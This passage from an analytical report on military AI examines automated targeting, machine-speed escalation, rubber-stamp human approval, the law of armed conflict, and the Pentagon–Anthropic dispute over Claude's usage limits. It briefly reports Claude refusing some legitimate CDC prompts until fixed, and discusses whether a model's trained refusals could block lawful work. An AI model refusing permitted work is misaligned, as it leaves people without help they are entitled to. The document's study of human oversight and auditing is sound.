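The version about human thought also counts against much of what people already do. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is a man has not deliberated about killing him. Working with software may also change how people see those they judge. Hill and Gerras cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which decision-makers rated job applicants as less human when they believed an algorithm had selected the applicants. Choosing job applicants is very different from choosing targets, but the result suggests that human approval doesn't guarantee respect.

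If dignity requires real deliberation, it gives armies a reason to restrict both automated killing and hurried approval. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Leonard Kahn (2022) favours restrictions over a complete ban, partly because limited use might serve a good cause. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow admits that this kind of argument has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but he considers them strong enough to support a ban.

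### Machines reacting to machines

Suppose two rival navies give their ships a simple defensive rule, which is to answer every attack with one more missile than the other side fired. A faulty sensor makes one ship fire a single missile, and each new salvo follows 20 seconds after the last. If a leader needs five minutes to understand what is happening and give the first order, the ships will already have fired 15 salvoes, a total of 120 missiles, without anyone having chosen a war.

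*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to explain this danger. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its parts affect each other so quickly that a failure can spread before anyone has time to respond. If the system is also complex, nobody can foresee all the ways it might fail. The article concludes that limiting automation to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects. The two navies illustrate this, since every salvo was a tactical decision.

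The outcome also depends on which decisions the rules let machines make alone. The navies could let machines intercept missiles but require a person to approve any return fire. Automatic interception might slow a crisis down, because leaders who trust their defences have less reason to strike back before they understand what happened. But a navy that waits for approval could lose ships to one that doesn't, which is the competitive pressure Sparrow describes.

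Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that AI will make wars faster. An enemy facing quick and accurate weapons has good reason to avoid a contest of speed and accuracy. It can feed false data to the software, spread disinformation or try to divide an alliance, so wars could become longer and less decisive. Both predictions could be right if similar forces exchange fast attacks at the start and a slow war follows. Neither work documents a real case of machines escalating against each other, and the simulated crises between language models ran in turns, so they didn't test the effect of machine speed.

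### When authority becomes a formality

In gradual substitution, a person keeps the formal authority to decide but loses the time, information or skill to use it. If an officer approves 50 strikes with one click, a human is formally in the loop, but the software has chosen all 50. Hill and Gerras describe how changing settings could have the same effect. On a busy night, officers might mark decisions as less urgent, switch from full reports to summaries, or let the software handle more cases by itself. Each change could look reasonable without looking like a decision to remove the human.

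*The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026), a review of 388 sources, describes people moving from thinking through options to validating those a machine generated. The sources are mostly publications about AI, so the review is better evidence of how widely people worry about this shift than of how often it happens.

Armed forces could look for it directly in their own records.

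| What to record | Sign that authority is becoming a formality |
|---|---|
| Time per decision | Officers spend no longer on hard cases than on easy ones |
| Rate of rejection | Officers reject far fewer recommendations than independent checks find to be wrong |
| Access to evidence | Officers can't open the original images and reports, or seldom do |
| Size of each approval | One click covers more and more targets |
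| Changes to settings | Officers relax the settings when busy and don't restore them |
| Work without the software | Officers can no longer do the task themselves |

Auditors should compare officers' rejection rate with the system's error rate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers reject 1%, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. If only 0.5% are wrong, the same officers might be rejecting too many. Review times can also mislead, because officers who know someone is timing them can leave a file open without reading it, so auditors should sometimes ask them to explain a decision from the evidence.

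Wood and Rebera suggest treating human judgement as a limited resource. An army could then deliberately automate some decisions and save its officers' attention for the rest. This is safer than pretending that officers carefully consider every decision.

### Three decisions compared

How much the arguments matter depends on the decision.

| | Intercepting a missile | Ordering casualties for treatment | Starting a war |
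|---|---|---|---|
| Can people reverse it? | They can replace a wasted interceptor, but not an airliner | They can change the order until a patient dies or becomes untreatable | They can agree a ceasefire, but can't undo the deaths |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Usually minutes | Often days or months, but less than half an hour after a nuclear warning |
| Agreement on the right answer | High, once the crew knows what the object is | High on medical urgency, low between equally urgent patients | Low, often even afterwards |
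| Ability to test | Good, using target missiles and simulations | Good for medical outcomes, poor for value judgements | Very poor |

The case for replacing the human is strongest in missile defence. A captain can make the judgement beforehand by setting the system to destroy missiles heading for the ship, and is responsible for switching it on. The dignity argument doesn't apply because a missile has nobody inside. But the system can mistake an aircraft for a missile and kill the people aboard, as the Patriot did in 2003, and then all the objections apply. The case is therefore much stronger for a ship in empty ocean than for one beneath a busy air route.

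In triage, letting software decide alone gains little if a medic is present and has time. If 40 casualties arrive and nobody is free to assess them, a machine's ranking could save lives, and a medic can correct it later. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is weak when the machine ranks patients by medical urgency, but much stronger when it chooses between equally urgent patients. Responsibility also matters, because a dead soldier's family may ask why he had to wait, and the software's ranking alone does not give them a reason. The dignity argument is weaker than in targeting because triage aims to save as many people as possible. Faster decisions also carry no risk of escalation.

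The case for replacing the human is weakest in the decision to start a war, where all four objections are strong. Leaders usually have time to think, and there are few comparable cases to learn from. Citizens disagree about what is worth fighting for, and they are owed an explanation by someone they can remove from office. In a nuclear warning, leaders lose the time to think, but the machine is also harder to test and its mistakes are worse.

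The same system can also end up making both the easiest and the hardest of these decisions. A navy might reasonably let a system shoot down incoming missiles by itself. If the navy later lets that system fire at the launch site, it has delegated the decision to attack another country, and a false alarm could start a war.

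## Which rules require a human to decide?

No treaty specifically forbids a navy from letting software fire at another country's launch site. The limits come from the general law on attacks, which states wrote with human commanders in mind, and from each government's own policies, which it can change. In the United States, a software supplier has also tried to impose limits by contract, and the Pentagon has fought it in court.

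### What the law asks of an attacker

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever weapon or software the attacker uses. Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the main rules on choosing targets. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it accepts the basic principles behind these rules as binding.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The age of the information matters because a barracks that becomes a school is no longer a lawful target.

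Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose software estimates that a strike on an ammunition store will kill four civilians. Whether the strike is lawful also depends on the military advantage of destroying the store, which may be large if the enemy needs the ammunition for an attack tomorrow, and very small if the unit that owned it has already withdrawn.

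People who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so a crew under fire has to check less than a staff that has had a building on its target list for years.

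The protocol sets no minimum time for a review. The test is whether the officer could feasibly have found out more, so the length of a check, whether 20 seconds or an hour, doesn't by itself determine whether it was lawful. Software can raise that standard by making more checks feasible. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help commanders assess all the information available to them. But it thinks an officer who relies on a single system's output to classify an object as a lawful target is unlikely to have met the duty.

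### Does a person have to make these judgements?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law as requiring people to decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive. It holds that they can't transfer responsibility for those decisions to a program. It doesn't object to computers that inform the decisions if users can understand and challenge the output, compare it with another source and take the time to think. This reading carries weight, but it doesn't bind states.

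The protocol partly supports the ICRC's view. Its duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only mean people, but it does not specify how closely a person must consider each target. The US government agrees that the duties belong to people, not weapons, but argues that a commander can fulfil them when deciding to use a system, without approving each target. An American white paper from 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, describes the "appropriate" level of human judgement as flexible, depending on the situation. Russia has also argued in UN talks that existing law is sufficient and that states should choose their own forms of control.

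Suppose a commander sees no civilians in a stretch of desert and switches on a system that will destroy any tank it finds there for the next two hours. If the system destroys ten tanks, that one judgement could cover them all on the American view. But if a bus stops beside the tenth tank after an hour, nobody weighs the passengers' lives against the value of destroying that tank, which is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position. Both sides want a human judgement, but they disagree about how many targets one judgement can cover and how long it stays valid.

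Decision-support systems largely avoid this disagreement because a person approves each target. The legal question is then whether that person did everything feasible to check the target, and a record showing only that somebody clicked "accept" isn't enough to establish that.

### A directive about weapons

The main American policy on the subject is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires that the design of weapons with autonomous functions let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The White House has ordered a review, but Oliverio still cited the 2023 version in September 2026.

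This requirement concerns a weapon's design, and a weapon that allows an officer to exercise judgement does not ensure that the officer does. A separate clause in the Department of Defense's summary requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, but it too leaves "appropriate" undefined. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clear up ambiguities that had been in the directive since 2012. The flexible wording lets the same directive cover a ship's missile defences and a drone that hunts vehicles, but it also makes a breach hard to prove.

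The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to Maven if Maven counts as separate from the missile that hits the target. If the Pentagon's lawyers instead treated Maven as part of the weapon, little would change, because the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software finds and ranks them first. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the special approval from senior officials that most autonomous weapons need.

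An officer's click has a large legal effect. If a command connected Maven's recommendations directly to a missile launcher, the combined system would be an autonomous weapon. It would normally be subject to the strictest procedure, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. If an officer must click to approve each recommendation, that review is not required, even if the officer never rejects one. The procedure does not test whether the officer's approval is meaningful.

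Congress has considered going further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise" appropriate judgement, and it covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. This would add a duty about how people act to the existing duty about how systems are designed. But the draft isn't law, and it keeps the word "appropriate". The 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, is more limited. It requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives the directive's review, so it doesn't affect software that never needed a review.

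### Rules in other countries and in international talks

Britain and NATO have written policies on military AI in general, so these policies apply to decision support too. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the main phrases in both. Governments have spent years discussing autonomous weapons in a UN group of experts. In September 2025, 42 states told the group that its draft text was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced voluntary declarations. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, but the United States and China did not.

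| Rule | What it asks of people | Covers decision support? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's JSP 936, version 1.1 (2024) | "Appropriate human oversight" | Yes | Internal defence policy |
| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Yes | Political commitment |
| UN expert group's draft | Human judgement and control over autonomous weapons | Mostly not | None unless states adopt it |
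| REAIM declarations | Human responsibility for military AI | Yes | Voluntary |

The rules that cover decision support are also the vaguest. An officer who approves 50 targets with one click could claim to have provided "appropriate oversight", and an inspector could not disprove it from that phrase alone. British policy also refers to "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter, but it adds that the human involvement should suit the context. More precise rules might limit the number of approvals per hour or require two independent sources for each target. An army could write such rules for one kind of operation, but countries would struggle to agree on them, and they could be dangerous in missile defence.

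### Nuclear weapons

The clearest promises concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, committing to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision.

If software wrongly told a president that missiles were on their way and the president ordered a launch, that would be consistent with the statement by Biden and Xi, because a person made the decision. The 2022 policy also covers "informing" the decision, so it would require a human role in producing the warning, as Petrov had in 1983. But a later administration can replace such a policy. The defence authorisation act for 2025 is harder to undo. It states as US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring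 positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions, though the provision is mostly about executing those decisions and authenticating orders.

None of these commitments includes a way for one country to check another's software. They may still be useful because they give officers and officials in both countries grounds to object if somebody proposes an automatic launch system.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

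The dispute over Claude began as an argument about who sets the limits on military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

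Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon says Anthropic, one of its suppliers, was trying to gain a veto over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception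 to its limits on either use. If so, the exception would have been useless to a missile-defence crew with 14 seconds to decide. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government more broadly, arguing that a military can't plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

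The Pentagon and Anthropic both say they don't want weapons that kill without human involvement, so their stated aims are closer than the dispute suggests. If the law already rules out everything Anthropic wanted to prohibit, accepting its terms would have changed little for the Pentagon. But the law of armed conflict doesn't clearly require a person to approve each target, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore lets the Pentagon decide how much human involvement is enough. One defense of this is that voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. The objection is that the same department then writes the rule, applies it and judges whether it has complied.

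On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal designations followed in March under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings, and the Washington court upheld the designation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

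| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because of a contract dispute |
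| Effect | Struck down one designation and the wider ban | Left the other designation in force |

The two courts disagreed largely because they applied different laws. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but held that only its actions mattered. The majority also held that the company had "manipulated" the product by training Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The courts also disagreed on a question of fact, whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

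On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation remained in force in late November. It bars Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government.

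Michael now describes a broader disagreement. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of his CNBC interview on 20 November, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. His description doesn't match the California court's finding that by early 2026 the company was insisting on only two restrictions.

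### What a supplier's terms can control

A contract can forbid a use, but the supplier may have no way to find out about a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or technically enforce its terms. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on the Pentagon, a whistleblower or the press to learn of a breach. The company also couldn't change a model or switch it off once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, which answers Michael's warning about interference during an operation.

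Training is a different kind of limit, because a model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it wherever it runs, which concerned the Washington court. A fixed model can't acquire new refusals during a battle, but it may already have some that the Pentagon hasn't found, and the next version may have more. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

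Neither kind of limit would necessarily improve human review. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't apply if Claude helps to rank 1,000 targets and an officer approves each one in a few seconds. Even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, an officer could still have approved targets that way. A supplier could require a minimum review time, but it would have the same difficulty finding out whether users complied.

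The customer can also buy from another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and several have since agreed to provide models for classified networks. A supplier's terms therefore work best when its competitors insist on similar ones. The Washington ruling may make competitors less likely to do so. The National Law Review warns that the government could now treat ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to send out software updates, as supply-chain risks.

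### Making human control checkable

The AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress at the hearing that Oliverio covered that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Checking whether humans have control requires testing a system before it goes into use and recording what happens afterwards.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires developers to verify a weapon's hardware and software and show that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions. Additional Protocol I requires its member states to review whether each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be lawful. States could review software that recommends targets as part of a method of warfare, but the protocol doesn't settle whether they must.

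The California ruling describes how the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. These tests can show how often the model is wrong. To find out whether people control it, testers would also have to plant errors and count the ones officers catch at the speed the operation demands, because a system that passes with ten recommendations an hour might fail with 100.

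Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that policymakers should ask whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards. He noted that a small change in a statistical model's input can greatly change its output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. An investigator would therefore need the exact version of the software, the data it received, its original output, and what the officer saw and opened before approving. An investigator could rerun the same prompt on a deployed version of Claude, which doesn't change, but the answer might differ, so a second run can't replace a record of the first.

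Keeping such records costs little compared with a missile, but it carries military risks. An enemy who obtained the records could learn about sources and methods, and officers might hesitate if they expected somebody to second-guess every approval. Armed forces could reduce both problems by keeping the records classified and giving access to inspectors outside the chain of command. Without records, even a well-intentioned military can't investigate properly, and the US military has already been unable to tell whether AI played a part in particular strikes.

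Somebody also has to run the tests and read the records. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff from 94 to 46. The office independently oversees the armed services' own tests, but he argued that it duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons. The services still have their own testers, who answer to the organisations that want the weapons. The cut of about 90% to the civilian-harm teams also removed people who might have questioned a target.

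In the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team to oversee its AI models and develop a common way to assess them. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could reveal faults that appear in several commands at once. But a supplier that can't see how the Pentagon uses its model can report only the incidents the Pentagon tells it about.
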